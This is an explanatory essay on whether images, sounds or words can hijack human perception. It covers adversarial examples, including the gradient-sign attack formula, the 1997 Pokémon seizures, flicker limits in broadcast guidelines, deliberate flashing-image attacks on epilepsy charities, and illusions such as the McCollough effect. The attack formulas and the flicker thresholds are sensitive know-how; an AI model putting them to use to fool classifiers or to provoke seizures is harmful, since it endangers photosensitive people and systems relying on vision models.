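# Can images, sounds or words hijack human perception? The evidence

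## What would count as hijacking perception

A cognitive hazard is a picture, sound, sentence or other stimulus that harms people because they perceive or understand it. Myths contain many, such as Medusa's face and the evil eye. A real example is the flashing light or bold patterns that can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) discusses both kinds under the heading of "neuropsychological hazard", meaning harm that information causes because of the particular way human brains work, and that a more idealised mind would escape.

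It is harder to say whether someone could design a stimulus that makes a person perceive, feel or do something against their interest or will. Fiction writers imagined the most extreme case, an image that disables anyone who looks at it. The idea became a research question after 2013, when computer scientists found that small, calculated changes to a photograph could make an image-recognition program label a panda a gibbon, or a school bus an ostrich. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported that such pictures also sway people who see them for a fraction of a second. MIT Technology Review covered the finding under the headline *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018).

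The researchers had themselves worried that somebody might retouch a politician's photograph to make voters find the face unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Five years later, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) added that an influence too weak to matter in any one person could still be reliable across a population, and that software could apply it automatically at very large scale. Neither group tested whether an altered photograph changes anyone's trust or vote.

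### How an attacker fools a classifier

An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a system misclassifies it. The perturbation is the change they made. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell the copies from the originals, yet AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every copy in one set "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. When they added enough of it to handwritten digits to make them barely readable to people, a classifier still got about half of them right, while calculated perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy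 to zero.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, which is different from a disagreement with human judgement, and that the change can be visible. If the definition required disagreement with human judgement or an invisible change, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because people cannot disagree with their own judgement and any change that alters what they see is visible.

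To compute a perturbation, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient. This is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, that gives how much the classifier's error would rise or fall if that value went up slightly. The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: look only at the sign of each number, and move every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error,

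x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where x is the original image, y its correct label and J the error. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) measures the error against that label instead and moves the pixels so as to reduce it. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull back any value that has strayed beyond the limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts the number of steps that a strong attack may need in the thousands.

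Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes this small can affect a classifier because their effects add up across many pixel values. A simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the products. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.01, shifting one value by 4/255 (about 0.016) moves the total by only 0.00016. But if every value is shifted by that amount, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the shifts push the total the same way and move it by about 23.6. Shifts of the same size in random directions nearly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.06. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues hold that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, and cite the success of their crude one-step method as evidence.

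The perturbation budget is the limit on the change, and researchers measure it in two main ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many values change. The ℓ2 norm covers the whole image and is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changes with the same ℓ2 norm can have very different maximum norms. In the picture above, shifting every value by 4/255 gives a maximum norm of 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Switching just 37 values from darkest to brightest gives the same ℓ2 norm, but a maximum norm of 1, the largest possible. Neither norm measures how visible a change is. Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared attacks under several such measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and concede that none matches human perception perfectly, so a change within a small budget may or may not look small to a person.

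### Why anyone expected this to work on people

All of this requires access to the classifier's internals, and nobody can read the gradient of a human brain. An attack on people is conceivable because of transfer, in which an input built to fool one system also affects another that its maker had no access to. Szegedy and colleagues built perturbed digits against each of six classifiers and tested them on the other five, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Transfer was therefore real from the start but unreliable. Later work made it more dependable by building each image to fool several models at once, since an image that fools five models is more likely to fool a sixth system, which can be a person.

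Whether a perturbation that fools an image classifier should also affect people depends on what it contains. If it exploits a quirk of one program's arithmetic, a brain has no reason to respond. But it may instead carry faint, real statistical traces of the target category, such as patterns that tend to occur with cats, which classifiers rely on much more than people do. A brain that has learned some of the same regularities might then respond a little.

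Defences have made image classifiers harder to fool, but the classifiers still don't match human perception. An adversarially trained network is an image classifier that learned from attacked images, so that small changes fool it far less often. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong networks of this kind, which label 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, they label 42.2% to 62.3% correctly. The researchers also generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of these classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about as often as chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.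 These pictures were selected to be difficult for the four classifiers, and 17 other robust classifiers did better, at 67.3% agreement, on pictures made to divide other models. Still, an attacker who uses such a network as a stand-in for human vision has only a rough approximation of it.

### Seeing, answering, acting, reacting

Talk of "hacking" brains conflates four effects. A stimulus may change what a person sees, so that a cat looks like a dog. It may change the answer they give, so that they press the "dog" button more often. It may change what they believe or do, such as whom they trust or what they buy. It may also cause a bodily reaction such as a seizure. Evidence for one effect is poor evidence for the others. For example, a person with photosensitive epilepsy sees the flashing light accurately and still has a seizure. Bostrom retells an experiment in which people watched a wheel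 of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries Africa has. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, though everybody had read the wheel correctly.

Most of the confusion comes from treating what people answer as what they see. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as though it is a dog. Someone who must name the animal in the cloud will say "dog", but their eyes have not deceived them. In a later Google study of slightly altered photographs, participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

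People's reports can also change because their judgement has changed. *No Evidence of Narrowly Defined Cognitive Penetrability in Unambiguous Vision* cites a study in which worse dart throwers gave smaller estimates of the target's size. When the experimenters repeated the study and told participants that the darts were defective, the link disappeared. This suggests that the throwers in the first study had been making excuses or inferences rather than seeing the target as smaller.

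*Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) explains that a simple two-way choice cannot, by itself, separate a shift in perception from a shift in decision. *The length of a piece of string*, a study of how people compare broken and unbroken lines, uses a check borrowed from the psychologist Linares and colleagues. It asks people which line is longer on some trials and which is shorter on others. If the broken line looks longer to them, they will pick it when asked which is longer and avoid it when asked which is shorter. If they just favour one kind of line when unsure, they will pick that kind under both questions.

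### Forced choice and the chance level

The two-way choice is nevertheless the standard method. In a forced choice, the person must pick one of the given answers, even when none seems right. This reveals slight leanings that they would never mention if asked an open question. With two answers, a person with no leaning picks each half the time, so the chance level is 50%.

Suppose people pick the answer the attacker wants 53% of the time. Over 1,000 choices that is 530, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often in about 3 of every 100 attempts. Over 10,000 choices it is 5,300, and the chance of at least that many heads is about one in a billion. (Real answers are not quite independent, because the same people and pictures recur, and careful studies allow for that.) So with enough data, a 53% score is real evidence of influence, but the influence is small, and more data doesn't make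 it larger. Out of every 100 answers, 50 would have gone the attacker's way anyway and, if the perturbation pushes only in that direction, it changed 3 and left 47 unchanged.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found this confusion in the results of Zhou and Firestone. Participants had chosen among 48 labels for each of 48 strange patterns, and around 90% of them agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. But chance was one pattern in 48, so a person who matched the machine on only two patterns counted as agreeing. Average agreement was about 10%, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half of the patterns. The critics calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored 45% on the original measure.

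The answer choices matter just as much. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the same patterns with four labels each, so chance agreement was 25%. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some obvious feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve that could suggest either a volcano or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%. The same images can therefore produce a large effect or almost none, so a percentage means little unless we know the other answer choices.

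### Yardsticks

Strictly defined, hijacking perception would mean that a sender chooses an outcome in advance and produces it in most people, including unwilling people who have been warned. Lesser influences fall short of this in different ways.

The share of people affected and the size of the effect on each person need separate figures, because an average combines the two. An average shift of three points could come from three people in a hundred switching completely, or from all hundred shifting slightly. Flashing lights are closer to the first case, since they severely endanger a small group and don't harm most viewers. The difference matters a great deal to the person exposed but may hardly matter to someone trying to tip an election.

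A weapon or an advertisement differs from a nuisance in that someone can control the outcome. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks on machines therefore applies to people too. Glare on a windscreen makes drivers misjudge things, but nobody can use it to make them see a particular object. Duration also matters, because an effect may vanish when the viewer takes a longer look or outlast the stimulus by hours.

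An influence may also depend on what the person does or knows. A volunteer in a forced-choice test has agreed to sit still, look where the experimenter says and give an answer, and an influence that depends on this cooperation may disappear when someone sees a billboard. Knowledge sometimes protects people, as it seems to have protected the dart throwers once they could blame the defective darts. Looking away protects against a picture if the viewer has time, but it helps less against a sound.

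An effect that is weak by every other measure can still matter if it spreads from person to person. Bostrom's example is the "Werther effect", named after the wave of suicides among young men that followed Goethe's 1774 novel. Several later studies have linked media reports of prominent suicides to copycat deaths. Few readers of any one report respond this way, but each death can lead to another report.

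## The 1997 Pokémon broadcast and seizures triggered by flashing images

The best-documented case of a moving picture harming a large audience happened on Japanese television on 16 December 1997. That evening TV Tokyo showed the 38th episode of *Pocket Monsters*, the cartoon known abroad as Pokémon, in which the heroes fight inside a computer. Shortly before seven o'clock, the character Pikachu hit an incoming missile with electricity, and the whole background flickered between red and blue for several seconds. Calls for ambulances began immediately afterwards, according to *Pokémon Story* (Hatakeyama and Kubo, 2000), a book that draws on TV Tokyo's official report. Kubo helped to produce the series.

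Animators call this kind of flicker *paka-paka* and routinely used it to make a scene stand out. In the episode, TV Tokyo's investigators counted 25 passages of flicker, strobe effects or rapid cutting that lasted a second or more, compared with an average of 7.6 in the 37 earlier episodes. No earlier episode had flickered the whole background between red and blue. Nobody meant to hurt the viewers, but in March 1997 four children had fallen ill while watching a cartoon on the public broadcaster NHK. NHK disclosed this only on 17 December, and admitted that investigating at the time might have prevented the Pokémon incident.

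*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) reports that 685 children went to hospital, while TV Tokyo knew of about 750, of whom 135 stayed overnight. Symptoms included seizures, disturbed sight and hearing, headache and nausea. An official inquiry concluded that over 10% of all viewers had reported symptoms. Jordan and Vanderheiden add that more people sought medical help after news programmes showed the clip later that evening. TV Tokyo had refused to hand over the footage, Hatakeyama and Kubo write, so newsrooms must have found it elsewhere. A separate, later wave took the total past 12,000 reported illnesses. Radford and Bartholomew, in *Pokémon Contagion*, attribute that wave mainly to anxiety after the news coverage.

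Most viewers noticed nothing wrong. One freelance producer had seen the episode several times before watching the broadcast at home, and even after the news broke he had no idea which scene was to blame. When a TV Tokyo employee called his children, who never missed an episode, to ask how that night's had been, they wondered why he was asking.

### One child in five thousand

TV Tokyo's research office estimated that 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12 were watching, or about 5,000 for each hospital case. In *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997*, Sheets gives the audience as 4.6 million households, or about 6,700 per case. The usual estimate is that 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. In *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures*, Fisher, Harding and colleagues (2005) apply that rate only to people aged 5 to 24, and think that about 1 in 10,000 people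 overall have seizures from light. Since the audience was mostly young, 1 in 4,000 is the better comparison. At that rate, about 860 of the 3.45 million children would have the condition, and the number who went to hospital was roughly four-fifths of that.

The close match is partly luck. Some of the 685 did not have seizures, and some children who did have them probably never reached a hospital. The audience figure also leaves out teenagers and adults. Still, the numbers are of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that the sequence affected a substantial share of susceptible viewers and seriously affected hardly anyone else.

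The 10% figure describes something much milder. A tenth of 3.45 million is 345,000 children, about 500 times the number who went to hospital. The 10% estimate may also be too high. *Patient background of the Pokemon phenomenon* (1998) surveyed children who came to clinics for other reasons in the following weeks and found that 603 of 662 had watched the broadcast, and that 30 of these (5.0%) had complaints of varying severity.

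Most of the children who had seizures had never had one before, so they could not have known that they were at risk. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* (Hayashi, Miura and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that 76% of the cases were first seizures. In a follow-up study described in HealthDay's *Epilepsy Predisposed Kids to Pokémon Seizures*, Japanese researchers obtained detailed records for 91 of the patients and found that 67 had no history of seizures. Only 13 of those 67 went on to have more, compared with 12 of the 24 who already had an epilepsy diagnosis. When the newly affected children did have more seizures, the likelier explanation is that the cartoon had exposed an existing tendency. Ten of the children with repeated seizures were later diagnosed with a generalised epilepsy, a type with a strong genetic component.

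### How flicker becomes a seizure

A seizure is a burst of abnormal activity in which large numbers of nerve cells fire together. A flickering picture can start one only if it excites enough of the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. The visual cortex is laid out as a map of what a person sees, with the centre of gaze taking up more of the map than the edges. A flash that fills more of the view excites a larger patch of the cortex, so watching a large television, or sitting close to a small one, raises the risk.

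The cells in that patch also have to fire together. An ordinary film scene excites the visual cortex too, but different parts of the picture change at different moments. When a large area changes back and forth regularly, many cells repeatedly receive the same signal at the same time.

In most people, other cells inhibit the brain activity that flashing images trigger before it can build up. Hanif and Musick (2021), in *Reflex Epilepsy*, suggest that this inhibition, which relies on the chemical messenger GABA, is too weak in photosensitive people. Contrast gain control, which reduces the visual cortex's response as a picture's contrast rises, is probably also faulty. Once the cells in one patch of the cortex are discharging together, the discharge can spread forward to areas that control movement. The person may then jerk, stare without responding, or lose consciousness and convulse.

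Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, consider the physiology of photosensitivity fairly well understood, whereas Kasteleijn‐Nolst Trenité and Löscher (2025), in *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*, call the mechanisms largely unknown. Both can be right, because there is good evidence that the visual cortex of photosensitive patients is too excitable, but the reason is much less clear. For example, their visual cortex has a larger electrical response to an ordinary visual stimulus than other people's does. The trait runs strongly in families, and geneticists have several candidate genes but no single cause. Some of the excess excitability is outside the visual areas.

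The red and blue in the Pokémon sequence differed fairly little in brightness, and the Japanese researcher Tobimatsu concluded after tests that the rapid change between the two colours was the main trigger (Salon, 1999). His team proposed a new category of "chromatic sensitive epilepsy". Jordan and Vanderheiden explain that deep red light excites almost only one of the eye's three types of colour receptor, so signals from the other two do not partly cancel its effect. The television set mattered as well. Investigators who visited the homes of 13 photosensitive children found that those who had had seizures during the episode owned sets that gave off more deep red light than the others' did.

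Dutch researchers later tested the colour explanation by reducing the colour flicker in the original scenes, especially between red and blue, and showing both versions to 25 people with visually triggered seizures. The University of Washington's *New TV Filter Battles Pokemon Seizures* reports that the original provoked a reaction in 56.5% of trials on a standard 50 Hz television and the altered version in 8.7%.

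Still images can also trigger seizures. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* describes patients who have seizures when they look at bold, motionless stripes. Their risk rises in proportion to the area of visual cortex that the stripes excite, as the account above would predict. Because the stripes don't move or flash, it is unclear where the rhythm comes from. One candidate is the gamma rhythm, a fast electrical oscillation that groups of cells in the visual cortex produce by themselves, and that high-contrast stripes evoke strongly even in people without epilepsy. Hanif and Musick cite evidence that gamma activity becomes more synchronised just before an abnormal discharge in photosensitive patients, and that its frequency varies with the amount of GABA in the visual cortex. On this view, stripes and flashes both lead to too many cells firing in step, with too little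 inhibition to prevent it. This evidence is correlational and does not prove that the gamma rhythm starts the seizure.

### Who is susceptible

Doctors test for photosensitivity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They flash a lamp at different rates and watch for a photoparoxysmal response, an abnormal discharge that the flashes provoke. The discharge stays at the back of the head in its mildest form and appears across the whole brain in its strongest.

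Estimates of how many people show this response run from 0.3% to 8%, or 12 to 320 times the share with photosensitive epilepsy. Age accounts for some of the spread. Hayashi and colleagues cite studies that found the response in 8.9% of healthy children but only 0.5% of healthy men. The response is most common between the ages of 10 and 20, and more common in girls than in boys. Most people do not grow out of it, and in one long follow-up 70% were still photosensitive. Hayashi and colleagues also describe a 34-year-old man who convulsed during a routine eye test that used flashing light, and who then mentioned that he had lost consciousness in a seizure four years earlier.

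People can have an abnormal EEG response to flashing light without having seizures. Kasteleijn‐Nolst Trenité and Löscher describe a 1953 study of 27 children with epilepsy who reacted to light. Five could have seizures in light of everyday strength, 15 only under intense, rapid flicker in the laboratory, and 7 showed only an abnormal EEG. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* states that the response is neither a seizure nor a diagnosis of epilepsy. The distinction is not always clear, however. A study that measured children's reactions during such "silent" discharges found that every child responded late. In another group of patients, only about half noticed the small jerks that the lamp provoked in them. Some people may therefore have brief visual seizures in daily life without realising it.

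Sounds and words can trigger seizures too, though in far fewer people. Hanif and Musick estimate that about 1 in 10 million people have musicogenic epilepsy, in which music sets off seizures. The trigger varies from patient to patient and may be a particular style or artist, church bells, or merely the thought of a melody. Some people have seizures when they read. No tune could cause seizures in a large audience, because the patients have no common trigger. Flashing light is unusual in that the same stimulus can affect thousands of people.

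### Limits on what broadcasters may show

Britain limited flashing in broadcasts before Japan did. Its regulators acted after a 1993 advertisement for Pot Noodle, a brand of instant noodles, caused seizures in at least three viewers. TV Tokyo modelled its rules on the British ones and consulted Graham Harding, the neurophysiologist whose research the British rules were based on. Japanese broadcasters published industry-wide rules on 8 April 1998, and Pokémon returned eight days later. That August TV Tokyo began using an automatic flicker detector, the "Anime Checker", to check programmes that might pose a risk.

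Jordan and Vanderheiden compare five current sets of guidelines, from the British regulator Ofcom, Japan's broadcasters, the International Telecommunication Union, the standards body ISO and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The guidelines limit how often the picture flashes, how much its brightness changes and how much of the screen is involved. Four of the five allow no more than three flashes in any second, and Japan's rules make an exception for moderate flicker. A change in brightness generally counts as a flash if it exceeds 20 candelas per square metre, a tenth of the maximum brightness the guidelines assume for a screen. Most set the area limit at a quarter of the screen. All five treat flashes of deep red as a special hazard, whatever the change in brightness, but only ISO and the W3C define these flashes numerically. A sequence breaks the rules only if it exceeds the limits on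 rate, on area, and on either brightness or colour, so a small warning light may blink quickly and a whole scene may change slowly.

No single limit protects everyone. Of the people who would react to the most provocative flicker, about 3% still react at the permitted rate, 7% at the permitted change in brightness and 39% at the permitted area. If the limits act independently, the share who would still react when all three are met is 0.03 × 0.07 × 0.39, or about 0.08%. A published model by Binnie and colleagues, which also assumes independence, gives 0.1%. That assumption is uncertain, because most experiments varied one factor at a time and kept the others at highly provocative levels. If 1 viewer in 4,000 would react to the strongest flicker, 0.1% of that group is 1 viewer in 4 million. TV Tokyo's report put the remaining risk at 1 in 3 million for a programme that follows all of Harding's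 advice. In an audience the size of Pokémon's, that would mean about one case instead of 685.

Later evidence partly supports the rules. According to Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues (2025), in *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, seizures that doctors attributed to television fell in Japan after the rules came in. Jordan and Vanderheiden report some success in both Japan and Britain. But older cathode-ray sets flickered constantly, whatever the programme, and flat screens largely removed that flicker over the same period, so the decline cannot be credited to the rules alone. Breaches also continued, and Ofcom found 30 broadcasts over its limits between 2005 and 2021. Viewers made 80% of the complaints that led to those findings.

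A programme can also comply and still cause harm. The phone company O2 withdrew an advertisement showing dancers at a concert after some viewers said it had given them seizures, although it had passed the standard flash test, according to Epilepsy Society's *O2 removes advert with strobe lighting*. The area limit is also out of date, because a quarter of a computer monitor on a desk fills much more of the viewer's field of view than a quarter of a television across the room. By the same model, if only a quarter of a monitor flashes, about 57% of the people who would react to a full flashing monitor remain at risk, on area alone. The W3C's rule, which allows for viewing distance, leaves about 16% at risk.

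### Looking away

People who know they are photosensitive can reduce their risk by sitting further from the screen, keeping the room bright and avoiding flashing material. Drugs also work well for many of them; Hanif and Musick report that valproic acid stops seizures in most patients. But doctors do not routinely screen healthy people, so someone who has never had a seizure has no reason to take these precautions.

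Reflexes offer little protection because people take at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see, and by then a screen running at 60 frames a second has shown nine frames. Shutting the eyes can make things worse, since eyelids let through a good deal of light. Epilepsy Action Australia's *Photosensitive epilepsy* (2026) advises people to cover one eye with a hand, or both if that is safe, and leave. Covering one eye helps because the flashes then stimulate less of the visual cortex.

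About 10% of patients with television-induced seizures feel a compulsive attraction to the screen before a convulsion, which makes it hard to look away. Some describe the pull as magnetic. A few photosensitive people bring on their own seizures, for instance by waving their fingers in front of their eyes while facing the sun. Flashing light comes closest to overriding what a person wants in these cases, which occur among people who are already ill.

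### Deliberate attacks

In 2008 attackers posted flashing animations on the online members' forums of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that some have called this one of the first physical attacks over the internet. In 2019 others spread flashing animations through Twitter handles and hashtags associated with the foundation, and in 2020 attackers targeted the Epilepsy Society, a British charity, in a coordinated Twitter campaign. The American journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure when he opened a private Twitter message containing a flashing image and a threatening text.

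The attackers had to find susceptible people, who gathered on the charities' pages. Even there, most readers could see the images without having a seizure, because flickering light tends to trigger seizures in only about 5% of people with epilepsy. An attacker also has little control over the result. Depending on the victim, the same image may cause a jerk, a blank stare, a convulsion or nothing, and it cannot implant a belief or steer an action. But the attack needs no cooperation from the victim, who only has to open a message.

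Section 183 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, known as Zach's Law, makes it an offence to send or post flashing content with intent to harm a person with epilepsy, so it does not cover careless posting. Swanborough's *Elon Musk's new X post puts people with epilepsy at risk* describes a nine-second flashing clip that Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), posted there without a warning. One user said the clip had caused her partner to have a seizure. The Epilepsy Society advised people to switch off autoplay.

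### Screening, new devices and generated video

A person can take 30 to 60 minutes to check one minute of suspect footage by hand. Since 2001, broadcasters have used software that does this by comparing successive frames. Online platforms started screening later and check less of their video. TikTok screens uploads for flashing and lets users skip what it flags, but *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (2025) finds that this option seems to apply only to recorded videos, not live streams. It also reports no known social media platform that converts risky videos into safe versions as it streams them. Viewers' own devices can also dim the picture. The video-call program Zoom added this for shared screens in 2022, and Apple added a setting in 2023 that dims flashing lights in anything its devices display. Such settings protect people from material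 that no regulator or platform has checked, provided they know they need them.

It does nothing about objects that flash by themselves. Gasparini and colleagues treated two unrelated girls who had seizures at age nine while looking at the same type of novelty pen, which has a flashing red light. Both girls stared without responding for several minutes. One had already had a similar episode on a fairground ride with strobe lights, but the other had never had a seizure before. When the first girl looked at the pen during an EEG, an abnormal discharge began within three seconds. Both took valproic acid and had no further seizures over the next one to two years. The pen's leaflet carried a warning, but Gasparini and colleagues considered such warnings vague and easy to miss.

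Video generators could add to the supply of flashing material, since anyone can produce a clip by describing it. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of seven such systems. Their physical harm category included requests for videos that could trigger photosensitive epilepsy, and they judged all seven systems unsafe in that category. The four open-source systems never refused a request in any of the benchmark's 13 harmful categories.

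This is good evidence that the systems lacked safeguards, but weak evidence that their videos were dangerous. Potter and colleagues took ten frames from each clip, which lasted up to ten seconds, and had another AI model, GPT-4o, rate them for harm. Frames that far apart can't show how often a picture flashes, so a clip that only looked like a strobe could have been rated harmful, and a hazardous one could have passed. The software broadcasters already use to check video frame by frame could measure the flashing directly.

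## Visual illusions and long-lasting aftereffects

Unlike flashing images, which seriously harm only a few viewers, visual illusions affect nearly everyone who looks at them and rarely do harm. An illusion is a picture or scene that looks different from what measurement shows. For example, equal lines may look unequal, or a still drawing may seem to turn.

Illusions happen because the light entering the eye is ambiguous, and the visual system has to estimate what produced it. The light a surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects. In a shadow that lets through a quarter of the light, a white square that reflects 80% sends out as much light as a black square that reflects 20% in full light. People usually need to know which square is white, so the visual system estimates the lighting and corrects for it. This is why a white shirt still looks white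 in a dim room. In some pictures, the same correction gives a misleading result.

In 1995 Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published a drawing of a cylinder casting a shadow over a chequerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are exactly the same grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* explains that viewers who call it brighter are sensibly judging the material of the square, whatever the lighting. Open Culture's *The MIT “Checker Shadow Illusion” Brought to Life* (2011) quotes Adelson's remark that the visual system is "not very good at being a physical light meter".

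According to *The paradoxical Checker Shadow illusion* (2023), the illusion works only while the squares seem to belong to a lit, three-dimensional scene, and a grey bar across them destroys it. Part of the effect may come from simple low-level contrast. Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* explains that a patch looks lighter when its neighbours are darker, as they are around the light square in the shadow.

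### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described the best-known illusion of size in 1889. Of two equal lines, one ends in ordinary arrowheads, which fold back over the line, and the other ends in fins that spread away from it. The line with the spreading fins looks longer. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) reviews more than a century of research on the illusion. In an experiment by Suzuki and Arashida, people were equally likely to call either line longer when the one with arrowheads was actually 28% longer. When blindfolded people traced raised lines with a finger, the difference was 30%.

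Psychologists still disagree about what causes the illusion. Richard Gregory argued in the 1960s that the fins resemble the corners of rooms and buildings. Spreading fins look like the far corner of a room, so the visual system treats that line as more distant and enlarges it. Other theories hold that people cannot fully separate a line from its fins, so their estimate shifts towards the length of the whole figure. Howe and Purves scanned outdoor scenes of grass, trees and slopes with a laser to measure the distance to every point. They found that image lines with spreading fins tended to come from physically longer objects than lines with arrowheads did. If the visual system reflects such regularities, the illusion is a reasonable guess about length that is wrong for a drawing. Amir and Firestone doubt that corners explain the illusion, since it also occurs with groups of dots and no lines,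 and they suspect that several mechanisms produce it.

Measuring the lines does not make them look equal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this as evidence that vision works largely independently of belief. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that people who recognise the figure and remember what they know about it will believe and say that the lines are equal, though one will still look longer to them.

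### Rotating Snakes

Akiyoshi Kitaoka's *Rotating Snakes* (2003) is a still picture of coiled rings that seem to turn, mainly when the viewer is not looking straight at them. In the grey version, each ring repeats four shades: black, dark grey, white, light grey. Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, measured the apparent motion by cancelling it. Their observers moved their eyes back and forth between two points above a disc that really rotated, and adjusted its speed with a knob until it seemed to stand still. This took a speed of about 1 degree per second, or one full turn every six minutes. When the observers looked directly at the disc, they were surprised to see it moving.

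The maker of such a picture can reverse the apparent rotation by mirroring the pattern, or stop it by arranging the shades symmetrically. Atala-Gérard and Bach also found, unexpectedly, that much lighter greys in the same order produced a weaker rotation in the opposite direction.

Researchers disagree about what starts the motion. Earlier studies attributed it to a slow drift of the eyes. Otero-Millan, Macknik and Martinez-Conde tracked the eyes of eight volunteers who held down a button whenever the snakes seemed to move. Science News' *Snakes swirl in blink (and jump) of an eye* reports that the volunteers blinked more, and made more of the tiny eye jumps called microsaccades, just before the motion began. Backus and Oruç (2005), in *Illusory motion from change over time in the response to contrast*, explain the illusion without eye movements. The visual system's response to a patch changes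 over time, depending on the patch's brightness and contrast, and in a lopsided sequence of patches these changes resemble the signal from a moving object. *“Rotating Snakes” with luminance control* reports that the picture also seems to turn when it merely appears and disappears. This fits both accounts, since blinks and eye jumps may matter because they refresh the image. Of the four published models that Atala-Gérard and Bach considered, only the one by Backus and Oruç could account for the reversed rotation, and only with a changed assumption about how the response adapts.

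### The McCollough effect

These illusions end when the viewer looks away. The McCollough effect is the strongest evidence that merely looking at something can change a person's vision for months.

The American psychologist Celeste McCollough reported the McCollough effect in 1965. She showed her students orange vertical stripes alternating with blue horizontal ones. Afterwards, black-and-white vertical stripes looked bluish and horizontal ones yellowish. Several minutes of viewing are enough to produce the tint, which grows stronger with longer viewing, up to at least two and a half hours. The article *McCollough effect* (Howard and Webster, 2011), which McCollough co-wrote under her later name, mentions that in the 1980s people who worked at computer terminals with green text complained that their children's homework paper looked pink.

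Jones and Holding (1975), in *Extremely long-term persistence of the McCollough effect*, suspected that earlier studies had underestimated how long the effect lasts, because repeated testing might weaken it. They tested one group of 16 people five times over 120 hours, and the effect fell steadily to zero. Five other groups of 16 each had their first test after a different delay. In these first tests the effect had hardly declined, even after 120 hours, but it was weaker in people who had been tested earlier and were taking their second test at 120 hours. Four further groups waited up to 2,040 hours, or 85 days, and the effect was still at more than half its strength. The groups were small and the comparison is between different people, but these limitations don't easily explain the gap between five days and 85.

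The effect does not fade during sleep in darkness, or in an eye patched for 25 hours. It seems to wear off when people see patterns that contradict it, and everyday scenes contain few of these. If so, looking repeatedly at test stripes should remove it.

People have little control over whether they acquire the effect. Howard and Webster cite experiments in which the coloured stripes alternated too fast for anyone to see their colours, and the tint appeared anyway. Paying attention also makes little difference. But the change is very narrow. Stripes of a particular orientation and width take on a particular tint, usually only in the eye that saw the original pattern. The tint depends on the orientation of the stripes on the retina, so tilting the head by 90 degrees should swap the colours. Experimenters have not managed to attach colours in the same way to faces, or to differently oriented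 curves and angles.

Some researchers explain the effect as associative learning, in which the visual system learns to link vertical lines with orange and then compensates. This fits how long the effect lasts and its survival in the dark, but a general learning mechanism ought to work for faces too. Others think that cells responsive to both orange and vertical lines become less sensitive, which explains why the effect is so specific and why the tint is the opposite colour. But changes in sensitivity usually wear off much sooner. Illusions Index's *McCollough Effect* puts the limit for the well-understood mechanisms in the retina at 40 minutes. In 1990 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a compromise, in which cells that are repeatedly active together come to inhibit each other more strongly. Such changes in the connections between cells could last longer. Whatever the mechanism, it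 may exist to cancel the coloured fringes that the eye's own optics produce along edges. People who wore prism spectacles for days stopped noticing the fringes the prisms caused, then saw fringes of the opposite colour when they took the spectacles off.

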